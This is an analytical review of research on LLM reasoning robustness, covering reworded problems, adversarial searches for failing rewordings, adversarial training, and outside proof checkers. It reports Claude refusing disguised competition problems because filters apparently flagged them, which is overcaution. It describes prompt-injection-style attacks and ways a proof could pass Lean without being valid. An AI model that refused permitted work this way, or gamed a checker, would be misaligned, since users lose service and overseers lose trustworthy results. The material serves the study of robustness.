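*FormInv* (2026) tested nine models on reworded mathematical theorems. On a set where accuracy was 86–96%, reasoning models were no more consistent than the others. On a harder set where accuracy was 38–81%, rewording affected every model more, and the two reasoning models were slightly more consistent than the rest. Changing a problem's form seems to hurt performance most when a model could barely handle the original, as with o1-preview in the tests by McCoy and colleagues.

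### Competition problems in disguise

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues tested much stranger changes in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (April 2026). They took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions and altered each in 13 ways. The mildest changes put "not not" in front of numbers and adjectives, or replaced words with their opposites. Harsher ones spelled every word backwards, interleaved the letters of two problems, or wrote the text into a grid in a zigzag. The prompt explained how to reverse every change except "not not", which needed no explanation. The numbers and the answer stayed the same.

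On average, the disguises lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Accuracy fell far more for open models, by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, but mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around them. In Humanity's First Exam, too, only Anthropic's models refused any prompts, though much less often. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, which lowered its family pass^4 by 4.4 points. A refusal is a failure for the user, but it is weak evidence about whether the model can reason.

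Most of these disguises are bigger changes than the ones Chollet had in mind, because a person would also find a problem harder to read with every word spelled backwards. Golikov and colleagues call the decoding trivial for someone with pen and paper, but they report no human results. Reversed spelling is especially hard for language models because it breaks words into tokens they have rarely seen. Gemini scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the zigzag ran horizontally and 65% when it ran vertically. The mathematics was identical, so the lost points reflect trouble reading the grid. All the models handled word substitutions fairly well, and these are the disguises closest to ordinary rewording.

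Some of the open models' answers were marked wrong because they reached the test's limit of 32,000 tokens. Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens on one disguise and solved none of the problems.

### Distraction by earlier reasoning

Golikov and colleagues thought that, besides having trouble with decoding, the open models did worse at the mathematics that followed because they had already written a long chain of thought. To test this, they put several undisguised competition problems into one prompt, asked the model to solve them in order, and scored only the last. All five open models, which had between 7 and 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem than when given it alone. The closed models held up better when they had to solve four problems in a row.

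The proposed explanation is attention dilution. To produce each token, a model takes a weighted average of information from the tokens before it. The weights add up to 1, and in the usual design every earlier token gets some weight. Suppose a model is working on its fourth problem and has 5,000 relevant tokens and 30,000 tokens left over from the first three. If each leftover token gets a thirtieth of the weight of a relevant one, the leftover tokens together still get a sixth of the total.

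Golikov and colleagues measured these weights in the three smallest open models and found something similar. While the models worked on the fourth problem, their middle and later layers gave between 10% and 16.5% of the weight to the earlier problems and their solutions. The researchers argue that future models need a way to clear their working memory between steps, for example by writing a summary and discarding the rest.

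If they are right, this weakens the optimists' case, because extra thinking time also produces extra text that can distract the model. But the measurement shows only that the models gave some weight to irrelevant text, not that this caused the errors. The models may also have had little training on prompts that contain several unrelated problems. Golikov and colleagues call the effect a structural limitation of the standard design, yet the closed models were less affected. Either those models use a different design, or better training can largely make up for the weakness.

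Reasoning longer about an easy question seems mostly harmless. In Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 4 Neon wrote about 12 times as much at its highest setting as at its low one, and its family pass^4 was about the same.

### Predicting which answers will break

If fragile answers share a feature, it should be possible to identify them in advance. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to do this. Entrants receive an olympiad-level problem and a model that solves it, and must predict from the model's internal activity whether it will still succeed when the problem changes. The organisers turn each problem into a template with a short program that computes the answer, so they can generate as many new versions as they need.

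The competition's organisers call an answer robust if no kind of change lowers the model's accuracy by more than 10 points, and spurious if some kind lowers it by at least 25. One team of entrants, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), reported in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* that the labels matched in all 20 pairs where two of the competition's four small models had labels for the same problem. Fragility therefore seemed to depend mainly on the problem, much as different models in Humanity's First Exam tended to fail the same prompt.

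The team guessed that the relevant property was difficulty, and measured it by how long a small Qwen model reasoned about a problem. They used 497 other problems to fit a formula that estimates this length from a model's internal state just after it has read the question. They predicted that an answer was robust if the estimate was short. These predictions were correct in 28 of 34 labelled cases, compared with 24 for predictions based on the length of the problem's text and 18 for always giving the same verdict for each model.

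That fits the idea that rewording does the most harm near the limit of a model's ability, but the evidence is thin. The team had used the same 34 cases to decide that easier problems should count as more robust. On the competition's hidden test for small models, their method got 10 of 14 cases right, only one more than constant verdicts did. Among problems from MATH, the easier ones were actually more fragile. Small models can be very fragile even on problems they normally get right. Rewrites that the organisers label "domain" lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by at least 25 points on 86% of the MATH problems it had solved.

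Most of the spurious labels on olympiad problems had little to do with wording. Six of the seven kinds of change leave the answer the same, but the seventh adds a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, so the right response is that no solution exists. In a sample of only seven problems, the contradiction was the decisive change 43% of the time, while surface changes were decisive at most 10% of the time. One of the small models, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, detected no such contradictions in 274 attempts and gave the answer to the original problem in 44% of them.

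Another model, Qwen3.5-4B, detected 23% of the contradictions in the fifth of problems whose text was most predictable to it, and 39% in the least predictable fifth. Problem length explains part of this difference, but the result still suggests that a model may process a problem's text less thoroughly when the problem is familiar, which is a milder version of what the sceptics mean by retrieval.

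### Fewer failures or different ones

A sceptic could say that failures are moving to new kinds of problems. After models stopped failing on changes to names and numbers in school arithmetic, researchers found them failing on overlapping keys in a picture, text in a vertical zigzag and contradictions in olympiad problems. Kelly and colleagues call the reliability floor a moving target, because people will expect more of models as they improve.

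But researchers found most of these weaknesses by looking for tasks that models fail. That method will turn up new examples as long as models fail at anything, so the examples alone can't show whether failures are becoming rarer. Comparing successive versions of a model on a fixed set of questions is a better guide. In most of these comparisons, failures fell quickly, in several cases by more than two-thirds. Many of the newer weaknesses also involve harder tasks than the old ones. If a model fails on a contradictory olympiad problem but its predecessor could not solve olympiad problems at all, the newer model has still improved.

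Visual errors are the best evidence for the sceptics' reading, since the pictures are easy for people and extra thinking barely helps the models. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% on the visual families, compared with 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra. On text questions that people find easy, the best models now rarely fail because of an ordinary rewording. GPT-6.2 Astra still fails about 11 prompts nearly every time, which is a reason to doubt that the remaining failures will vanish completely. However, those prompts all come from a set chosen to be troublesome, and there are too few of them to project a trend.

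Google launched Humanity's First Exam with a three-week contest offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The number of ideas contestants discard before finding one that works would be better evidence of the failure rate than the winning entries will be.

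## What happens when the change is chosen to cause failure?

A contestant who discards hundreds of ideas before finding one that fools a model is running a search. Chollet's claim about rewording is about the worst case, so whether it is true depends on what such a search could find, and average scores can't settle it.

### Why search finds rare failures

If one in 100,000 fair rewordings of a question makes a model answer wrongly, its average accuracy on them is 99.999%. Someone who tried ten a day would take about 27 years, on average, to find a failure. A program that tries a million at random should find about ten failures. Its chance of finding none is (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

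Making failures rarer gives only limited protection. If training cuts the failure rate tenfold, to one in a million, the same program still succeeds 63% of the time. The rate would have to fall to about one in 100 million to cut the program's chance of success to 1%. A good search program also does better than random guessing, because it can keep the rewordings that bring the model closest to an error and build on them.

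An average failure rate can also make more questions seem breakable than really are. A rate of one in 100,000 could come from one question in a thousand that fails on 1% of its rewordings, while the other 999 never fail. However long a search ran, it would then break only that one question in a thousand, and Chollet's claim would be false for that model. The consistent reasoning paradox doesn't settle whether the claim is true, because the failures it guarantees are on enormously long questions.

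### Searching for natural rewordings

In *SECA*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) searched for rewordings that make a model answer incorrectly. They expected these to be rare because good models already answer most test questions correctly. One language model rewrites a question, another rejects rewrites that change its meaning, and the program keeps those that make the tested model most likely to give a particular wrong answer. An acceptable rewrite of "what is p in 24 = 2p?" might ask which number gives 24 when doubled.

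The study used 347 multiple-choice questions on which all seven models had given the correct answer the highest probability. An attack counted as successful if, in at least one of 30 trials, the model chose a wrong option and gave a false or unfaithful explanation for it.

| Questions with at least one such failure in 30 trials | Original wording | Wording found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | 48.2% | 80.3% |
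| Llama 3, 8B | 63.5% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 10.2% | 36.9% |

With the original wording, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano failed on fewer than 10% of questions in most subjects. The search raised the failure rate by at least 20 percentage points in most of them.

The middle column shows how much of this is chance. If Llama 3 8B made an error on 3.3% of attempts at every question, it would get 63% of them wrong at least once in 30 attempts, even without any rewording. A rewording that raised the error rate only slightly could therefore count as a success. The search also found no harmful rewording for 63% of the questions when it was run on Qwen, a small model from 2024. A longer search might have found them, but the result doesn't suggest that every question has a harmful rewording that is easy to find.

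Some of the rewordings may have changed what the question meant. The paper reports no such errors, but the model that checked for them was the same one used during the search to reject rewordings that changed the meaning. When two people reviewed a sample of its verdicts, they agreed with only 77% and 68% of its decisions that two questions were equivalent. Liang and colleagues consider this reasonable agreement, but there could still be a fair number of cases in which the model being tested correctly answered a question that had changed.

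A follow-up from August 2026 removed much of the randomness by having models always choose the most probable token. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) gave models a text and a question about it, then searched for rewordings of the question that made the answer unfaithful to the text. The table shows how many of each model's originally faithful answers became unfaithful under one search method.

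| Faithful answers spoiled | Financial documents | General topics | Texts that contradict common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 14% | 47% |
| GPT-5-nano | 25% | 22% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 25% | 24% | 70% |
| GPT-5-chat | 16% | 10% | 57% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 51% | 40% | 57% |

The search worked best on the dataset whose text was deliberately false, because a model could "fail" there by giving the true answer. Declining to answer also counted as unfaithful, and about 23% of the failures across the three datasets involved hedging or declining. Even so, rewording turned between a tenth and a half of the answers on the other two datasets into failures, far more than ordinary rewording does with good models.

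Sharma and colleagues found no general link between a model's size and its resistance to these rewordings. They say their test focused on smaller, non-reasoning models, and they leave open whether larger reasoning models fail in the same way. Liang and colleagues also left reasoning models to future work.

### What size and training add

The most systematic study of model size is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, which Howe, McKenzie and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They trained models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters to sort texts into two classes. The six tasks included recognising spam, telling whether a film review is positive, and judging which of two words is longer. An attacker could add a short string to the text, searching for one that would change the model's answer. The string is usually gibberish, so this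 is a cruder change than a natural rewording, but it does not change the correct answer.

Increasing model size alone made models harder to fool on some tasks but not others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in the Pythia series and less than 20% of the time against the largest, which had 12 billion parameters. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On word length, size made no clear difference. Attackers succeeded more often against models of every size when they used more computation.

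Adversarial training, which means training a model on the changes that fooled it, worked much better. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 of the altered texts to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of texts from the pool and ordinary texts. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness.

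The protection carried over only partly to new attacks. The models had trained on strings added at the end of a text. When the attacker put the string nine-tenths of the way through, the larger models kept most of their protection and the smaller ones lost more. When the string came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. This somewhat supports Chollet's view of patches, though the larger models' success with the first variation shows that a patch can also work on cases it wasn't made from.

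Howe and colleagues asked how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. At every model size they tested, the attacker had the advantage: when a defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore that success rate by less than doubling the compute used for search. For example, if the attacker's compute grew with the square root of the defender's, doubling the defender's compute would increase the attacker's by only 41%.

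They think this might change because the balance shifted toward defenders as models grew. They measured the computation each side used as a share of the computation used for the model's original training. When defenders used the same share, attackers needed a larger share against larger models than against smaller ones. If that continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more computation than defending it.

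That is a long extrapolation from models that are small by the standards of 2026. Gleave (2024), one of the researchers, was less hopeful in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk about an earlier stage of the work. Gleave said that defenders had to use orders of magnitude more resources than attackers, and that larger models are harder to break but also more attractive targets. However, these comparisons count the resources an attacker needs for a single text, while the defender's resources protect the model on all texts. An attacker who wants to fool a spam filter with a million different emails may need far more.

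### More time to think

Adversarial training requires some idea of what attacks to expect. In January 2025, OpenAI reported a defence that doesn't, in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* by Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues. They gave the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini problems in addition, multiplication and competition mathematics. Each prompt contained a marked passage that the model was supposed to ignore. An attacker controlled this passage and used it to try to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer.

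Attackers with more resources succeeded more often. But for any fixed amount of resources, their success rate tended towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, even though the models had not been trained against these attacks. The third goal was a partial exception, because a model that hardly reasoned at all also resisted the attack well, apparently because it couldn't do enough computation to follow the attacker's pattern and multiply by seven. For that goal, the attack worked best when the model reasoned slightly more than this.

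An attacker with unrestricted control over the numbers that represent the passage inside the model, which ordinary users don't have, soon overcame this defence nearly every time. Some attacks also got a model, especially o1-mini, to think less, which made it easier to fool. The models were also told which passage to ignore, whereas a person who adds a remark about small kiwis to an arithmetic problem doesn't mark it as irrelevant. These experiments therefore show that thinking helps a model follow an instruction under attack, but only suggest that it would help with misleading wording.

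Wu, Xiang and colleagues replied in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (NeurIPS 2025) that the benefit of longer reasoning depends on what the attacker can see. They first confirmed the benefit on open models. QwQ-32B correctly ignored an unrelated instruction in a text about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% of the time with 16,000.

The result reversed when they looked for unwanted material anywhere in the chain of thought, which an attacker could read if the developer displayed it. On this measure, one 14-billion-parameter model went from about 90% robust to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. They explain the drop with the same formula LeCun used. If each token has a 0.01% chance of containing unwanted material, the chance of at least one such token is 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000.

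The first result matters more if the goal is a correct final answer, because a model can write something wrong in its reasoning and still answer correctly. The second matters when the reasoning itself has consequences. Wu and colleagues point out that some models use outside tools while they reason, and a model can't take back an email it has already sent.

Extra thinking also helped much less with altered pictures. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that in OpenAI's tests, the share of images altered to fool another model that also fooled a version of o1 fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest setting. They argue that reasoning about an altered input helps only if the model already represents that input fairly well. Giving a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model more time made it only slightly more robust, but the same extra time helped considerably after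 they trained its image-processing part on altered pictures. This fits the results of Humanity's First Exam, where extra thinking barely helped with pictures.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

More thinking makes models less accurate on some text questions. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models counting questions whose answer was always two. For example, they told a model that it had an apple and an orange, then asked how many fruits it had. They put up to five distractors, either statements about probabilities or pieces of computer code, between the description and the question.

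With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time on the version with probabilities. When the researchers asked it to reason at length, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%. The simple answer often appeared in its reasoning, but it then returned to the distractions, as if every detail in the prompt had to be useful. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied less. On standard arithmetic tests, including one with irrelevant sentences, longer reasoning did not cause a similar drop in the models' accuracy.

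DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop, from 70% to 30% with five distractions, but that figure comes from a different comparison, between the shortest and longest of five answers sampled for each question. Confusion early in an attempt may make the answer both long and wrong, so the length needn't have caused the error. When the researchers set R1's reasoning budget directly, its accuracy on this task stayed about the same. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and model it tested with distracting material, but it also sorted answers by length, so the same doubt applies.

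### Leading models in 2026

Newer models handle many irrelevant additions well. In *QMFOL* (2026), a test of 576 logic problems, adding 20 distracting statements to each problem lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 98.1% to 96.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 99.7% to 98.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell further, from 85.9% to 76.6%. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that typing errors did more damage, lowering GPT-5.4's accuracy by about 9 points on average in its standard mode and 15 in its thinking mode. The paper concludes that reasoning amplifies the disruption, but it used only 100 questions in each of four tasks, so chance could account for much of the difference between modes. Neither paper searched for the changes that would do the most harm.

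False information causes far more errors than irrelevant information. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added a plausible false claim supporting a wrong option to each of 10,932 medical questions. Average accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. GPT-5.4 abandoned 36% of its correct answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned 65% at its high reasoning setting. When the prompt contained a true statement supporting the correct option and false statements supporting all the others, average accuracy was 70.5%.

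A false medical guideline isn't a small change, since it could mislead a person too. The right way for a model to respond to one also isn't obvious. Sharma and colleagues counted it as a failure when a model answered from its training rather than from a false text, but Zhou and colleagues counted relying on a false text as the failure. To do well on both, a model would have to infer from the prompt whether the user wants the truth or a report of the text's claims.

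In *Seirênes*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) came closer to a true search on problems with a single right answer. They trained a model both to write misleading hints for mathematics problems and to solve the problems despite the hints. The hint-writer's reward was the drop in the solver's success rate. If the solver got 7 of 8 attempts right without the hint and 3 of 8 with it, the reward was 0.5. A hint for a problem that the solver could never do earned no reward, so the training concentrated on problems that the model could solve but might get wrong when misled.

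Hints from the 4-billion-parameter version lowered the accuracy of top GPT and Gemini models by about 4 to 5 points. The small model had trained only against itself, so hints developed against the larger models would probably lower their accuracy more. The same training raised the solvers' average scores on seven ordinary mathematics tests by 7 to 10 points, with the largest gain in the smallest model. Developers can therefore use a search for failures to improve a model, although they then need to run a new search on each improved model.

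## Does a checker outside the model count?

Developers can add an outside checker to catch a model's errors instead of training the model to avoid them. Sceptics and optimists agree that this works when the checker is sound, but they disagree about whether it counts as self-checking. Sceptics say the checker is what makes the combined system reliable, so the system's success is no evidence that models can check themselves. Optimists say that a system that calls a checker when it needs one is checking itself.

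### Models that propose and critics that decide

In 2024 Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a design called LLM-Modulo, in which a language model suggests a plan and outside critics accept or reject it. If a critic finds a fault, the software reports it to the model, which tries again. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) applied the design to travel planning by turning the requirements for a trip into critics. The loop stopped when every critic approved the plan or after ten rounds. If the critics are sound and cover every requirement, any plan they approve is correct, even if the model can't plan or verify anything itself.

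A sound verifier rejects wrong answers, but the model still has to produce right ones. GPT-4 failed on most of Stechly and colleagues' graph colouring problems even with a sound verifier. Similarly, a program that typed random symbols into a proof checker would never get a false theorem accepted, but it wouldn't prove anything interesting. The right answers from a model with a verifier are therefore due partly to the model.

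The verifier in LLM-Modulo also depends on the model's work. The model translates plans into a form the critics can read, helps users fill gaps in their requests, and helps experts write down the rules that some critics apply. If a traveller asks to arrive before dinner and the model records this as a 9 p.m. deadline, a sound critic will approve a plan that gets the traveller there at 8:45. Someone has to check the translation, and the design includes people who can.

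The optimists' claim is hard to test when the system can easily send every answer to an outside checker, because it then doesn't have to judge which answers need checking. That judgment matters only when each check takes a lot of time or money, for example because the checker is a human expert.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematics has the best outside checkers. Lean, the one used most widely in this literature, is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. Its kernel, a small program, tests whether every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules of logic. Anyone who trusts the kernel can accept a theorem that passes without trusting the author or understanding the proof.

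A submission could still pass without proving the intended statement by leaving a placeholder where a proof should be, redefining a term to make the statement trivial, or switching the kernel off. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a test on open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős, describes a program that blocks these tricks. The program rebuilds each proof in isolation, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and requires the statement and its definitions to match a trusted copy exactly. Users still have to trust the kernel, this program and the software that isolates the proof.

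Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) gives a simple example. An agent played a game, wrote down the rules it had inferred, and used them to prove in Lean that the player could not win within a set budget. The proof was valid, but the rules were slightly wrong. The agent reported that winning required a budget of at least 20, but the true minimum was 19.

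The same problem affects research mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an agent settled nine of 353 formal statements about Erdős problems. The nine statements came from seven problems, but the agent unambiguously resolved only four of those problems. The answer to one of the others depended on which meaning of "density" Erdős intended.

A person therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original, which is usually much less work than checking the proof. For example, in October 2026 OpenAI released a 199-page paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers. The formal statement of the paper's main result is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*).

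Formal checking can also reject good mathematics. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, particularly if it relies on published results missing from Lean's library. Models are now helping to add them. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that Claude took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean.

### Who checked the mathematics of 2026

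The best-known results of 2026 relied on different kinds of outside checking.

| Result | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|
| Disproof of the unit distance conjecture (May) | Nine outside mathematicians |
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (July) | Anyone, by direct calculation |
| OpenAI's results on ten open problems (August) | Lean |
| Announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis (November) | Lean and two independent verifiers, with mathematicians' own assessment still to come on November 21 |
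| Counterexample for the invariant subspace problem (December) | Anthropic's researchers, then Lean and other proof checkers |

Erdős's unit distance conjecture proposed a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's model disproved it with methods from a distant branch of number theory. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. According to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), Timothy Gowers, who assessed the proof, wrote that he would have recommended it to the field's leading journal without hesitation.

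The Jacobian conjecture says that a certain kind of polynomial formula can always be reversed by another polynomial formula. Claude Fable 5 found a formula of this kind, in three variables, that can't be reversed. A reader can confirm this conclusively with algebra, by calculating one determinant and showing that two different inputs give the same output. Finding the formula was harder than checking it. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, called the counterexample extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

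*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says that OpenAI published Lean proofs for all ten of its August results. In November, an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. On November 21, Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* reported that more than 175,000 modules had passed formal checks, including those by two independent verifiers, and that further tests and assessment by mathematicians were still to come.

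The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with well-defined lengths and angles) maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. Claude built an operator that does not. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a Lean version passed computer checks. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) then ran the proof through three separately written kernels, so a bug in one of them was unlikely to affect the result. The auditors also confirmed that the statement concerned Hilbert spaces, not the broader class of spaces for which mathematicians had found counterexamples in the 1980s. When they removed the word "closed", which makes the claim false, Lean rejected the proof.

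These results don't show how often the same models wrongly believed they had solved a problem, because companies mostly announce successes.

### How many approved proofs were wrong

In a 2026 Google DeepMind paper, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini, on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. Aletheia includes a verifier that judges proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. The verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians could clearly grade 200 of them, and found 137 of those (68.5%) fundamentally flawed.

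Of the remaining 63, only 13 answered the question Erdős meant to ask. The other 50 were technically correct but answered a different question, because Aletheia had misread a term or the problem was recorded incorrectly in the database. Lean would have rejected the 137 flawed proofs but not these 50, since their logic was sound.

The 68.5% figure depends on how hard the problems are as well as how good the verifier is. If the 488 answers that didn't pass were all wrong, Aletheia produced about 625 wrong answers, and its verifier accepted 137 of them, or 22%. Suppose instead that 90% of the answers had been right, and the verifier accepted all of those and 22% of the wrong ones. Only about 2.4% of the answers it passed would then be wrong. On open problems, where right answers are rare, even a fairly good checker can pass more wrong answers than right ones.

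Later systems seem to have done better. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. By October 10, it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, according to Leech and colleagues. The withdrawals amount to less than 1% of the problems, though nobody could have read everything in four days. OpenAI itself warned that results without a formal proof might contain mistakes (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

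OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and released 372 results, or about 9%. About 9% of Aletheia's attempts were technically correct, so the two can be roughly compared. Assuming OpenAI's model answered every problem, the selection process would have let through only about 1% of the wrong answers, even if a tenth of the released results turned out to be wrong. But that process included formal proofs for 42% of the results, so the model's own judgement accounts for only part of that filtering.

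How many proofs count as wrong also depends on whether every step must be right or only the main conclusion. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a separate AI system to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its field. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 that OpenAI's internal models had missed, and experts confirmed them, but every paper's main conclusion survived revision.

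Some systems estimate their own shortcomings fairly well. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its verifiers estimated a score of about 32 out of 42, and the official graders gave it 30. The verifiers' estimate therefore accounted for most of the points the system lost, although errors in scoring individual problems can cancel out in the total.

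When Lean checks the proofs, wrong ones never reach a human reader. In Adamczewski and Bloom's main test, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of 68 Erdős conjectures. Its other 66 attempts reached the spending limit without a verified proof, and no expert had to spend a day looking for the flaw in any of them.

### Fields without a sound verifier

Most mathematical papers are still written in ordinary language, and most other fields have nothing like Lean. In these cases, people must rely on experts, other models, or both to check the reasoning.

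In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), 30 mathematicians graded 39 AI-written solutions to ten research problems. For seven of the problems, at least one system produced an acceptable solution. The mathematicians often found that a solution covered routine steps in great detail but skipped over the hardest one, sometimes by citing a paper that didn't contain the result.

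Model verifiers tend to be lenient with this kind of gap. In one case from *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one value, and a verifier from ByteDance accepted the step. The weakest step in a proof can therefore be the one a verifier is least likely to reject.

Nie and colleagues set a verifier's strictness so that it rejected at most 5% of valid proofs, then measured how many invalid proofs it caught. The open model gpt-oss-120b caught 36% of invalid research-level proofs when it judged each proof 16 times and they counted the votes. Adding more votes eventually stopped helping.

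Their own method has two parts. The first goes through the proof in sections and lists possible errors. The second judges separately whether each listed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. This raised the share of invalid proofs caught to 58%, and further training raised it to 62%. If only 5% of the proofs were valid, an expert would have to read about 14 proofs to find each valid one with simple voting, and about nine with the new method. The researchers deliberately used weak models, so stronger ones would probably do better, but a checker that misses 38% of invalid proofs can't replace the expert.

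Even the best models can repeatedly miss the same mistake. During work on the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, Nie and colleagues' system found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a set of AI tools for economic theory, warns that failing to refute a claim doesn't prove it, since the model that proposes a lemma and the model that checks it may share a misconception. Numerical tests can help, but some of its tests used only one set of random numbers, so a false claim could have passed by luck. In economics, an expert can at least examine the proofs, which isn't possible in fields that depend on unwritten knowledge.

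### When a cheap check is enough

In these fields, knowing when to call an outside checker is a skill. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a weak check, which is fast but fallible, from a strong one, such as inspection by a person. The weak check scores each answer from 0 to 1, and might use agreement among a model's repeated answers or a rating from another model. The system can then accept the answer, reject it or run the strong check.

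Suppose a strong check counts as a loss of 1, accepting a wrong answer as a loss of 20, and rejecting a right one as a loss of 5. If W is the true probability that an answer is right, the expected loss is 20(1 − W) for accepting it, 5W for rejecting it and 1 for checking it. When the scores are accurate probabilities, the policy with the lowest expected loss is to accept answers that score above 0.95, reject those below 0.2 and check the rest. Kiyani and colleagues prove that some policy with two thresholds is always optimal under this condition.

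But accurate probabilities aren't always useful. If half of a model's answers are right, a check that scores every answer 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Under the policy above, the system would run the strong check every time. The weak check lets the system skip strong checks only if many of its scores are close to 0 or 1.

Because real scores may be inaccurate, Kiyani and colleagues designed an algorithm that adjusts the two thresholds as it works. It also sends a small random sample of its confident decisions to the strong check. Otherwise, it could keep accepting wrong answers undetected. The user sets targets for the share of wrong answers the system accepts and the share of right answers it rejects.

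The guarantee holds for any model, any weak check and any sequence of questions, but it can be loose. If the system audits 10% of its confident decisions, the guarantee still allows the share of wrong answers it accepts to be roughly ten percentage points above the target, even after 10,000 wrong answers. In the experiments, error rates settled close to the 15% targets.

| Sudoku puzzles | Solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
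|---|---|---|
| Weak check only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Algorithm, with both targets at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Strong check every time | 44.2% | 5.32 |

The optimists' skill, choosing when to check, added roughly four percentage points to the algorithm's score on the puzzles. The algorithm solved 43%, while a system that used the strong check on a random 54% of the puzzles would use as many strong checks and solve about 39%. On the hardest problems from MATH, the weak scores were less decisive, and the algorithm needed two strong checks per problem to reach 60%, compared with 2.8 checks for 63.5% when it used the strong check every time.

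Even when the error rate by this measure is low, many of the answers the system accepts can be wrong. If it accepted only 5% of Aletheia's roughly 625 wrong answers, that would be about 31 wrong answers, alongside at most 63 right ones. About a third or more of the accepted answers would be wrong.

The guarantee is also an average over all questions. If someone sends the system many questions that fool the weak check, the random audits will reveal the problem and the system will send more answers to the strong check. But a single question chosen to fool the weak check will probably not be audited, and the system will accept the wrong answer.

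## Measurements that would tell the two views apart

Sceptics and optimists both expect present models to make mistakes and newer ones to make fewer. A wrong answer that a checker missed therefore doesn't separate the two views, and neither does the reply that the next model will probably get it right. The two sides disagree about whether the error rate is approaching zero or some fixed minimum, whether models are getting better at checking or only at solving, and whether it keeps getting harder to find a wording that makes them fail.

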